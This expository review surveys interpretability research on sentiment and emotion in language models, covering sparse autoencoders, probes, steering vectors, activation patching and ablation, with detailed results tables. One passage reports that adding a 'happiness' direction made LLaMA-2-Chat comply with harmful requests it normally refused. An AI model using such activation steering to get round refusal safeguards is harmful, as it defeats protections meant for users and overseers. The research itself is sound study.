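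GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters produced increasingly deep ones, with groups much like those in a psychologists' emotion wheel from 1987. On a second set of scenarios, the largest model picked the exact word only 15.2% of the time, but it picked a word from the correct group, out of six broad groups, 87.1% of the time. This resembles what Iyer and colleagues found in hidden states, although the trees are evidence only about the models' answers.

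### Features from a sparse autoencoder

PCA can't find more axes than the space has dimensions, and the axes must be at right angles. If a model stores its features in superposition, PCA will mix them up. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Researchers train it to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = δ(Wx + b)

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_L f_L

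The directions f are the autoencoder's features, which far outnumber the dimensions of x. Each z is how strongly a feature is active, and the function δ sets weak activations to zero. Training favours a close match to x with few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of grief, but training doesn't guarantee this.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to the hidden states that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B produced for single words. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten closely associated words, such as "joyful" for joy, and collected every feature that any of these words activated. In their main Gemma example, this gave an English "emotion space" of 8,249 features, about half of the 16,384 in the autoencoder's dictionary.

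They then trained another network to compress the features of 9,215 words into three dimensions, and found that all three correlated with valence and arousal. This is weak evidence that the two scales organise the hidden states, because the network was guided by emotion labels, and any map that separates joy words from grief words will correlate with valence. The two-way split that Iyer and colleagues found is more convincing because they found it without using labels.

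A better test used the features to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features common to the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary, and clearly better than features outside both spaces. Predictors trained on one language also worked on the other, though less well. So the models seem to store the valence of English and Chinese words in partly the same way. Arousal was again harder to predict than valence.

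### Straight line or banana

Scoring a text by its projection onto a sentiment direction assumes that sentiment varies along a straight line, with neutral texts somewhere in the middle. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, using a sentence-embedding model, a small transformer that turns each sentence into one vector. They averaged the model's token vectors, so they studied internal representations rather than output probabilities, but the model doesn't generate text.

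They used human ratings to compute centroids for negative, neutral and positive sentences. They then took the vector from the negative to the neutral centroid and removed its component along the negative-to-positive line, as in directional ablation, leaving only the component perpendicular to that line.

In a collection of fairy tales, hymns, poems and Hemingway's prose, neutral sentences lay to one side of the line, so the sentences as a whole formed a curve. The straight line still worked well. Directions found in one collection correlated with human ratings in another at 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 in their own.

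Three centroids from real data will never lie exactly on a line, so the important question is why the neutral one is off it. Neutral sentences may cover different topics from the other two groups. The offset could also reflect arousal, because people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more arousing than neutral states, which gives a V shape when arousal is plotted against valence.

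Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found such a V in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a probe for every pair of emotions, used its accuracy as the distance between the two, and drew a flat map that preserved these distances as closely as possible. The map fitted human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that valence and arousal organise emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The banana could be the same V, but nobody has checked whether it is.

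Choi and Weber conclude that the space is only slightly curved, so straight directions remain a reasonable approximation. Their maps should be read with some caution because they used only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and these probably had the most obvious wording. A two-dimensional map also leaves out most of the structure, since the distances between Gemma's 20 emotions spread over roughly 17 dimensions.

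### Human-like processing or the statistics of language

Wu and colleagues conclude that language models represent emotion in a "remarkably human-like manner". But static word vectors, an older and much simpler technique, arrange words in a similar way. They give each word one fixed vector based on which other words occur near it, and they don't process sentences.

Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, measured the valence of a static vector w as

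(average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all these cosines

with 25 words of each kind. In seven sets of English vectors, this score had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with people's ratings of 399 words. The correlation was 0.73 to 0.85 in six other languages, and 0.75 to 0.82 in vectors made from English texts of each decade since 1800. "Funeral" tends to occur near words like "grief", and that is enough to place it on the unpleasant side.

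Wolfe and Caliskan used the same score on GPT-2's hidden states. With each word placed in the sentence "This is WORD", their best reported correlation was 0.87, after they removed two principal components from layer 8. So on isolated words GPT-2 did no better than the best static vectors. The correlation reached 0.90 in sentences such as "It is very pleasant to think of WORD", but Wolfe and Caliskan had picked each sentence to match the human rating of its word, so the sentence itself revealed part of the rating.

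Arousal is also weaker than valence in static word vectors, so this pattern isn't unique to language models. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) reports correlations of 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal from static vectors. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.71 and 0.23 from a language model's representations of single words. The difference between the two arousal correlations may overstate the advantage of static vectors, because their axes were fitted directly to the ratings and the word lists differ.

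A match with ratings of isolated words therefore can't show that a model processes emotion as people do. A better test needs texts in which the words suggest one emotion and the situation suggests another. Wolfe and Caliskan came closer to this by putting words into clashing sentences, such as an unpleasant word after "It is very pleasant to think of". In layer 11, the correlation with the word's own rating was 0.55, down from 0.76 in the bland sentence. The hidden state changed with the context, which a static vector can't do, but averaging in the static vector for "pleasant" might produce a similar drop.

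*Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) hides the target word, so BERT has to build the word's representation from the surrounding words alone. Those words have their own valence, so the representation may still simply average their valence.

Pairs of sentences with exactly the same words in a different order would test whether the human-like arrangement of emotions comes from vocabulary alone. One such pair is "She thought the tumour was benign, but it was malignant" and "She thought the tumour was malignant, but it was benign". Averaged static word vectors are identical for the two, but people would rate them very differently. Researchers could collect human ratings for many such pairs and compare them with both the hidden states and the averaged vectors. If the hidden states match the ratings, the layers must have combined the words into something that word co-occurrence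 alone can't supply. If they don't, the arrangement probably comes from vocabulary.

Even a clear success would not show that the model combines the words as people do, because it could have learned from text what usually follows "but it was". To support that claim, researchers would need to show that the model misjudges the same sentences that people do, and that deleting the valence axis causes the mistakes they predicted.

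## Adding a direction to change the tone of the output

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes, whereas probing and mapping leave the output unchanged. Radford and colleagues ran a similar test on a single unit when they fixed the value of the sentiment neuron. Researchers have taken directions from classifiers, pairs of words, averages of labelled text and the model's activity in response to an instruction. Some of these directions change the tone of nearly every reply, while others that detect a concept just as well have almost no effect.

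### From a sentiment classifier to a push

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used a sentiment probe to control the tone of a model's output. They trained a single-layer classifier on the hidden states of GPT-2 (345 million parameters), averaged over tokens, using a version of SST with five grades of sentiment. They then steered the output with the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the probability of the desired label fastest.

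For a two-class linear probe with direction w, which gives a text the probability p of being "positive", the gradient has a simple form:

gradient of log p with respect to h = (1 − p)w

Following the gradient therefore means moving the hidden state along the probe's own direction w, in steps that shrink as p approaches 1.

Dathathri and colleagues did not change h itself, however. They changed the keys and values that attention stores for every earlier token. A key helps to determine how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and a value is what they receive from it. The gradient has to pass backwards through the network to reach the keys and values, so the push differs from text to text. For each new word, the procedure is:

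1. Run the model and compute the probability of the desired sentiment from the text so far and the likely next word.
2. Move the stored keys and values a small step along the gradient, and repeat this 3 to 10 times.
3. Recompute the next-word probabilities and draw a word from them.

Without a constraint, this soon produces unnatural text that scores well on the classifier, like images altered to cause image classifiers to make errors. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also penalised departures from the unaltered model's predictions and blended the altered and unaltered models' probabilities.

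In the evaluation, GPT-2 continued 15 openings such as "The potato" and "The country". People compared the continuations in pairs for sentiment and rated their fluency, and a separate classifier trained on IMDB reviews classified their sentiment. In two of the four conditions, GPT-2 generated several continuations and the method's own sentiment classifier selected the best.

| | Right sentiment, people (%) | Right sentiment, IMDB classifier (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
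|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.3 | 52.2 | 3.54 |
| Unaltered, best of several | 41.5 | 62.2 | 3.65 |
| Steered | 39.6 | 64.4 | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of several | 73.7 | 78.8 | 3.29 |

Steering doubled the human score, but so did letting the model write several continuations and picking one, which doesn't change the hidden states or reduce fluency. Reaching 73.7% required both methods, with steering still adding 32 points (compare the second and fourth rows).

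Classifiers can misjudge steered text. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to write positively. The IMDB classifier labelled 77.8% of its texts positive, while people labelled only 13.3% positive. People were comparing these texts with the best steered ones, which probably lowered their figure, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 64-point gap. Most later studies relied on automatic judges.

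### Vectors from sentences and from single words

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used no classifier to find their vectors. For a given sentence, they searched for a single vector z that makes a frozen GPT-2 with 117 million parameters write exactly that sentence. The search maximises

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + …

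where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence. Added in the middle of the network's 12 layers, even at the first position only, such vectors reproduced sentences from films, novels, news and Wikipedia almost perfectly.

"Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models" (2022) changes sentiment by finding vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences and subtracting one average from the other. It then adds a multiple of this difference to the vector of a new sentence, after the seventh attention step. A classifier fine-tuned on Yelp judged whether the sentiment had flipped, and the overlap in wording with the original sentence measured how much of it was kept. The results were about as good as those of some earlier systems built for the task, but well behind the best.

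The result depended heavily on the strength of the added direction. "The taste is excellent!" came out unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the model repeated the word "bitter" over and over, and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

A vector can make GPT-2 write nearly any sentence, so it isn't surprising that one can make it write a positive sentence. Adding the average difference between the vectors for positive and negative sentences also changed the tone of new sentences, which is more informative because it means the two sets of vectors differ in a consistent way. But these vectors came from a search, and GPT-2 may never produce anything like them when it processes ordinary text.

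In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from the model's ordinary processing of just two words, "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" at one layer, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the result near the start of another prompt. The unaltered GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For such demonstrations, the paper printed the most compelling of three attempts. When they added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", the model still wrote insults.

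They tested the "Love" minus "Hate" vector more systematically on two other models, Llama 3 8B and OPT 6.7B. The task was to continue 1,000 IMDB reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier judged the sentiment of the continuations. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

| | Negative to positive (%) | Perplexity | Positive to negative (%) | Perplexity |
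|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unaltered | 41.7 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3, steered | 66.9 | 15.2 | 26.8 | 8.6 |
| OPT, unaltered | 44.5 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| OPT, steered | 56.4 | 21.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 |

The unaltered models already turned more than 40% of the negative reviews positive, so steering accounts for only part of the 66.9%. Steering added 12 to 26 points, and perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a review that suddenly changes sentiment is improbable even when it is well written.

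### Averages of labelled text

A vector from two words depends heavily on which words the researcher picks. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, averaged over thousands of texts instead. For each style s they computed

v = mean(h over texts in style s) − mean(h over texts in all other styles)

With two styles, the style vector is the ordinary difference of means. The researchers used Yelp reviews for sentiment and about 5,000 GoEmotions comments for six emotions. They added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, after a small trial to choose the layers. Probes at those layers were almost perfectly accurate, but accuracy was already very high from layer 3 onwards, so it would have been little help in choosing.

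Konen and colleagues scored the answers with an emotion classifier and with VADER, the word list that Keeman used to check his stories. On 49 open questions, such as a request to describe a work of art, the scores moved in the intended direction as the steering got stronger. On 50 factual questions they hardly moved. Konen and colleagues welcome this as a sign that steering won't easily disturb factual answers, but answers to questions like "What is the capital city of France?" also leave little room for sentiment.

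Their printed examples are more revealing than the scores:

- Asked for an anecdote about a vacation, the model pushed towards "positive" described a family trip to the beach. Pushed towards "negative", it invented racist abuse and a physical attack. The push changed the events of the story as well as its style.
- Asked about family life in 1980 and pushed towards "positive", the model wrote mostly about meals. The positive direction came from restaurant reviews, and food came along with it.
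- Asked how to deal with a rude customer and pushed towards joy, the model apologised politely. There is no obvious joy in the reply.

The difference of means should cancel whatever the two groups share. Negative restaurant reviews mention food too, so it is odd that meals appear. Perhaps the positive reviews discuss food more, while the negative ones complain about service.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios for six emotions, without keywords that would reveal the emotion. They recorded the hidden states of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, subtracted them in pairs and took the first principal component of the differences as the direction for each emotion. They then added each direction at the layers where it had detected the emotion well. The model's tone changed markedly, although the paper illustrates this with examples and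 gives no success rate. Adding the happiness direction also made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refused, while adding the sadness direction did not. Later studies extended steering to appraisals (judgements about an event, such as who caused it) and to Anthropic's model Claude.

### Emotion circuits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, compared three ways of making a model reply with a given emotion. They had GPT-4o-mini write 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, split equally among good, neutral and bad outcomes. They gave each description to Llama 3.2-3B six times, each time with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger."

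For each event, they averaged the last token's hidden state over the six emotions and subtracted this average from each of the six hidden states. Since the event is the same in all six, the differences reflect the emotion in the instruction. They then averaged these differences over events to get one direction per emotion at each layer.

With these directions and a new set of 480 events, they tested:

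- **Instruction.** The model receives the written instruction to reply in that emotion.
- **Direction.** The model receives no instruction. At layers 11 to 20, the researchers add the emotion's direction to the hidden state of the last input token.
- **Circuit.** Again there is no instruction. The researchers select about 560 neurons and attention heads and add to each the average difference in its activity that the emotion instruction had made.

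They chose neurons by multiplying each neuron's activity by how far its output points along the emotion direction. They chose attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the hidden state's projection onto the direction fell. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion.

| Matching replies (%) | Instruction | Direction | Circuit |
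|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| All six | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.7 |

The circuit beats the single direction, mostly because of the results for surprise. Its lead over the plain instruction is much smaller, with about 10 failures in 2,880 replies against about 30. The judge was given the target emotion and answered only yes or no. It did not score fluency or whether the reply still dealt with the event.

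Wang and colleagues think the natural tone of the replies, with exclamations like "Whoa", suggests that the model generates emotion internally instead of complying with a cue. The tone is weak evidence for this, because the added activity was recorded while the model was complying with a cue.

Adding the direction back to the selected neurons and heads reproduces part of the instruction's effect, so one would expect a success rate close to the instruction's.

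The evidence that the circuit is necessary is also indirect. Switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons per layer sharply reduced the hidden state's projection onto the emotion direction, while switching off random neurons did not. The experiment did not measure whether the replies became less angry or sad.

In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Written instructions worked 84–96% of the time for all six. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist steering toward negative emotions. If so, the model still usually expresses anger when a prompt asks for it. The low rates may also occur because the steering strength or layers that suit one model don't suit another.

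### Pushes outside the natural range

If adding a direction changes the tone of the output, that rules out the possibility that the direction has no effect on the output, like the variable a in the three-number example. A probe can't rule this out. Turner and colleagues write that the success of steering demonstrates that models "use" the information, but that doesn't follow, as the variable c in the same example shows.

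Steering results are most likely to mislead when the added vector is large. Turner and colleagues also steered GPT-2-XL with "Anger" minus "Calm", and found that the vector they added was nearly ten times as long as the hidden state it was added to. They estimated that the vector determined about 90% of the result and the prompt 10%. The later layers never processed such a state in training, so their response to it may be weak evidence of how they process an angry text.

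Other studies, including that of Khan and colleagues, used much smaller pushes. Wang and colleagues added

8 × RMS(h) × v

where v has unit length and RMS(h), the root mean square of the hidden state's coordinates, is its length divided by the square root of their number. Llama 3.2-3B has 3,072 coordinates, so the push is 8/√3072, or about 14% of the hidden state's length. That sounds modest, but it happens at ten layers in a row. If the pushes point in similar directions and nothing counteracts them, they add up to more than the length of the original state.

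To check whether a push has made a hidden state unnatural, researchers can project the hidden states of many real texts onto the direction and compare scores. This is more direct than checking the state's length. If the angriest real texts score 6 and the pushed state scores 40, the state is outside the natural range, even if its length seems normal. A pushed state that scores below 6 can still be unnatural if it combines high anger with the other features of a calm text.

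Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. At a strength of 1, the random vectors had little visible effect on the text, and at a strength of 10 they changed it noticeably but left it coherent. So the angry tone came from the anger vector's direction and not just its size. A stricter control would be an equally long vector for an unrelated concept, because a random direction in 1,600 dimensions will mostly miss the directions that later layers respond to.

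The anger vector also failed on Llama-13B. With the same layer, strength and pair of words, the model completed "I think you're" with "a very lucky person".

### Tone or emotion words

Steering can also succeed by making emotion words more probable. In a transformer, the score of each possible next word k is roughly h·uₖ, where h is the final hidden state and uₖ is a vector for that word. If no later layer removes the added vector, the new score, ignoring the normalisation before the last step, is

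h·uₖ + αv·uₖ

If αv·u is 3 higher for "sad" than for another word, adding αv multiplies the probability of "sad" relative to that word by exp(3), or about 20. This doesn't require any later layer to use the vector. When Konen and colleagues pushed too hard towards sadness, the model described a woman with "a sadly sadly sadly sadly", as one would expect from such an effect. That output would still count as a success if scored with VADER or many emotion classifiers.

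This direct route can explain at most the first word of the reply, because Wang and colleagues applied the vector only to the last token of the input. Later words could be affected only through attention to that token or through the words already written. The second may matter a lot, because once a reply begins with "Oh no!", ordinary next-word prediction will tend to keep it anxious. Forcing the same first word on an unsteered model would show how much of the effect comes from that word.

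Turner and colleagues also tested whether their vector merely injects the word "Anger". They took the difference between the two words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had at most a very small effect, so they conclude that the layers in between contribute most of the anger. But hidden states are much shorter in the earliest layers, so the added vector was also weaker. The experiment would be more convincing if both vectors had the same length.

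Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B express one of 27 emotions. For each candidate feature, they took the dot product of its direction with every word vector uₖ and listed the 25 words with the highest scores. They then added the direction to the last token's hidden state at a middle layer during generation, and five other language models classified the emotion in the text.

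By this test, steering could produce all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 in Gemma. The paper calls most of the successful features "naming-gates" because the steered text names the emotion. Some of these features didn't favour the emotion's name in the word list but still led the model to write it, so the list alone can't rule out an effect on vocabulary. In Llama, joy and adoration required several features at once.

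The two models also expressed emotions differently. Llama tended to name them, while Gemma more often evoked them through scenes and images. Llama did much better when judges were asked what a text "primarily expresses", but the two were nearly equal when judges were asked only what it "plausibly evokes". The stricter question therefore favours naming emotions, which is the behaviour that makes steering hardest to interpret.

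### Directions that read well and steer badly

Zou and colleagues found that the direction that best detects a concept can be poor at producing it. They studied "utility", meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They derived directions by several methods and tested how well each could pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. They also cut 250 scenarios off in the middle, had the model continue each one while pushing it toward higher or lower utility, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the push toward higher utility gave the more positive ending. The direction from a logistic regression probe was the most accurate detector but had almost no effect on the endings. The difference of means did best across all the tests.

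Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts and two Gemma models. Most of the concepts are not emotions; their running example is the Golden Gate Bridge. For detection they computed the AUROC on texts written by language models. For steering, a language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

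3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three component scores is 0, so a fluent reply that ignores the question gets 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for the added direction on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
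| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, and word counts scored within 0.03 of the best detector. The difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe, but far less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. Choosing autoencoder features for their ability to detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. With every method, stronger steering made the replies follow instructions less well.

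Two numbers are enough to show how a perfect probe can be a bad control. Suppose a hidden state (a, b) depends on a review's sentiment and on its length, and the model's output depends only on the sign of a:

| Review | a | b | a − 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, positive | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Short, positive | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Long, negative | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Short, negative | −1.9 | −0.3 | −1 |

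If all four kinds are equally common, the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along a. The probe with the largest margin uses a − 3b, because subtracting 3b removes the influence of length and leaves only sentiment. Both directions classify every review correctly.

To make the short negative review positive, we have to raise a above zero. Along the difference of means, this takes a push just longer than 1.9. The probe's direction is (1, −3)/√10, so a push of length 1 raises a by only 0.32. Bringing a to zero takes a push of about 6, which also moves b from −0.3 to −6, twenty times as far from zero as it ever gets in a real review. The probe's direction mostly corrects for length, which helps detect sentiment but is useless for steering and takes the hidden state far outside its natural range. Nobody has shown that this is why probes did so badly in AxBench, but it would produce the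 same pattern.

Autoencoder features may have scored low partly because of how researchers chose them. AxBench used automatically generated labels, which often describe single words and miss broader concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to help select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. This is a large improvement, though still below prompting.

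Similarly, Presa and Oliveira found that the features that best detected boredom and excitement promoted words about waiting and festivals, respectively. This makes sense for a detector, since people in boring scenes are often waiting and people in exciting ones may be at a festival. But adding the boredom feature would more likely produce a story about waiting than one told in a bored tone.

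## Swapping and deleting sentiment and emotion

Steering can push a hidden state far outside the range that real texts produce. Activation patching instead substitutes a value recorded from another text, and directional ablation only removes the hidden state's component along one direction. Both come closer than steering to testing whether a model relies on sentiment or emotion in ordinary use, though some published results are weaker than they look.

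### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

The most detailed patching study of sentiment is by Tigges and colleagues (2023). *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version with the same main figures. The study uses toy film reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible".

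They recorded the hidden states at the adjective and used them to find a sentiment direction in five ways. Four methods took the direction from the difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, the line between two k-means cluster centres, and the first principal component. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), searches for the direction along which patching changes the model's answer most.

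DAS comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For sentiment it works as follows:

1. Start with a random direction v and a pair of reviews, one positive and one negative.
2. Run the model on the positive review, but replace the hidden state's projection onto v with the projection from the negative review. Do the same the other way round.
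3. Measure how far the model's preference between positive and negative words moves towards the other review's answer.
4. Adjust v slightly to increase this movement, and repeat with other pairs.

The model stays frozen. The other four methods use only the hidden states and sometimes their labels, while DAS also uses how the rest of the network processes an altered state.

### Reading a direction and causing a change

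Tigges and colleagues then patched along each direction in Pythia-1.4b. They used toy reviews with new adjectives, as well as 460 pairs of phrases from SST, each phrase followed by "Review Sentiment:". They had discarded the 17% of SST phrases that the model classified wrongly.

| Method | Toy answers flipped (%) | SST answers flipped (%) | Average shift on SST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 |
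| Difference of means | 81.8 | 17.4 | 27.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 | 30.8 |
| k-means | 72.7 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 | 17.8 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

This is the clearest contrast in the literature between reading sentiment and changing it. Every row uses the same model, texts and edit, and differs only in how the direction was chosen. On SST, the DAS direction flips the answer three times as often as the probe's direction. But the probe's direction was better at labelling single words as positive or negative. When Tigges and colleagues tested directions from the first layer of Pythia-2.8b on this task, the probe's direction agreed with GPT-4 90.5% of the time and the DAS direction 80.8%, the lowest of the five.

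The flip rates exaggerate the gap somewhat. In the last column, 100% means the model's preference has reversed completely, so an answer flips only when its shift passes 50%. The DAS direction shifts the preference about one and a half times as far as the probe's direction, which is enough to push many more phrases past 50%.

Tigges and colleagues regard all five directions as noisy estimates of a single one, because they are similar. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the cosine between the DAS and probe directions is 0.86. This is an angle of about 31 degrees, so the DAS direction has a component of length 0.51 at right angles to the probe's. If the same is true in the layers where patching works best, the two directions could easily have different effects.

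A direction trained to change answers will change more of them, so the perfect score on toy reviews isn't surprising. The SST result is more impressive because the direction came from a few dozen adjectives in one template, yet worked on phrases by professional reviewers followed by a different question. Searching for two or three directions together made SST results worse (49.0% and 39.4%), probably because the extra directions let DAS fit peculiarities of the toy reviews.

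It is less clear that the direction represents sentiment as a single concept. Geiger and colleagues found a representation that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, but they could split it into representations of the individual words. A sentiment direction might likewise be a collection of word detectors that happen to point the same way.

Negation gives some evidence that, by the later layers, the DAS direction reflects a word's sentiment in context and not just its usual sentiment. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples such as "You never fail", in which a word's usual sentiment is reversed, and tracked the projection at that word onto the DAS direction through the layers of GPT-2 small. The projection changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of the examples. The test only measures the projection, so it doesn't show that the model's answer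 depends on the reversal.

### Deleting the direction

To find out whether a model needs some information, researchers can remove it and check whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this a general method in *Amnesic Probing*. They remove a property that a probe can recover, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measure the effect on the model's word predictions. Removal can take several rounds of training a probe, deleting the direction it uses and training another on what remains, until a new probe does no better than chance. They found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses the property for its predictions.

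In the three-number model (a, b, c) introduced earlier, a and b both equal the sentiment, but only b affects the answer. Amnesic probing would delete both a and b, and the answer would disappear. This would correctly show that the model uses something the probe found, but it would not show that a has no effect on the answer.

Tigges and colleagues deleted their DAS directions from Pythia-2.8b while it classified SST reviews. At every layer and token, they set the hidden state's projection onto the direction to its average over the dataset, so that positive and negative reviews received the same value. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

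The starting accuracy is 100% because Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that the model had classified correctly. This selection makes the damage look larger. Some correct answers were so close that almost any disturbance would flip them, and the sample had no errors for a disturbance to correct. So the 76% applies to the reviews the model had got right, and doesn't mean that three quarters of its general ability to judge sentiment depends on one direction.

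The margin between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" also fell by 71% on average, so the drop in accuracy probably didn't come mainly from examples where the two scores were already close. The random directions are a weaker control than they seem. Pythia-2.8b has 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average only 1/2,560 of a hidden state's squared length, and deleting it barely changes the hidden state. The sentiment direction may contain much more.

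### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also deleted the sentiment direction only at commas. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but accuracy fell by 18 points, to 82%. That drop is 36% of the margin over chance, and nearly half of the drop from deleting the direction at every token.

Next they replaced the whole hidden state at each comma with the average hidden state of a comma. This lowered performance by 19 points, hardly more than deleting the sentiment direction alone. So for this task, nearly all the useful information at the commas seems to lie along that direction. This is also the most reliable of the deletion results, because it doesn't depend on DAS or any other method of choosing a direction.

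The researchers call this pattern the summarization motif. The model collects the sentiment of a phrase at a punctuation mark or a neutral noun, and later tokens get it from there. They studied it with short stories. In one example, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both receive an invitation. The model then has to complete "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous".

One experiment swapped "loves" and "hates" and patched the values, the information that later tokens receive through attention. It kept the attention pattern fixed so that the model couldn't attend to different tokens instead. Patching only the phrases before the commas lowered the margin for the right answer by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%, and patching everything lowered it by 75%. About half of the effect therefore passed through punctuation.

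The effect of patching the full stops, relative to patching the phrases, grew with the length of the irrelevant text about hats that followed each preference. The ratio was 0.29 with no added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The experiment tested only four lengths, too few to show what happens in long documents, but the trend fits the idea that the model uses punctuation to summarise the preceding text.

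In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the toy-review task to nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last occurrence of "movie", and others copy it from all three places to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Probing only the emotional words or only the last token will therefore miss the intermediate step at "movie".

### Moving an inferred emotion

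Film reviews usually state their sentiment, but the crowd-enVENT descriptions used by Tak and colleagues often recount only an event, so the model has to name the emotion the writer felt. They tested ten models from five families, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. They kept only descriptions for which the model gave the same emotion as the writer, which left at least 2,700 of 6,800.

One study tested whether the middle layers, where its probes stopped improving, affect the model's answer. It took two descriptions with different emotions and copied the activations at the last token from the first description's run into the second's, five layers at a time. The patch succeeded if the model then named the first description's emotion.

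Copying the full hidden state had no effect in early layers and worked well from the middle layers on. In Llama 3.2 1B, the change came at about layer 10 of 16. Success in the last layers is expected, because by then the last token's hidden state contains nearly everything that determines the answer.

In the 1B model, copying only the attention output worked at layers 9 to 11 and failed at earlier and later layers. Copying only the feed-forward output worked at slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues infer that attention in the middle layers gathers emotional information from the description and writes it to the last token, where the feed-forward layers process it. Switching these components off gave consistent results. A grammatical task in the same format depended mostly on the final layers, so the middle layers aren't simply where the model prepares any answer.

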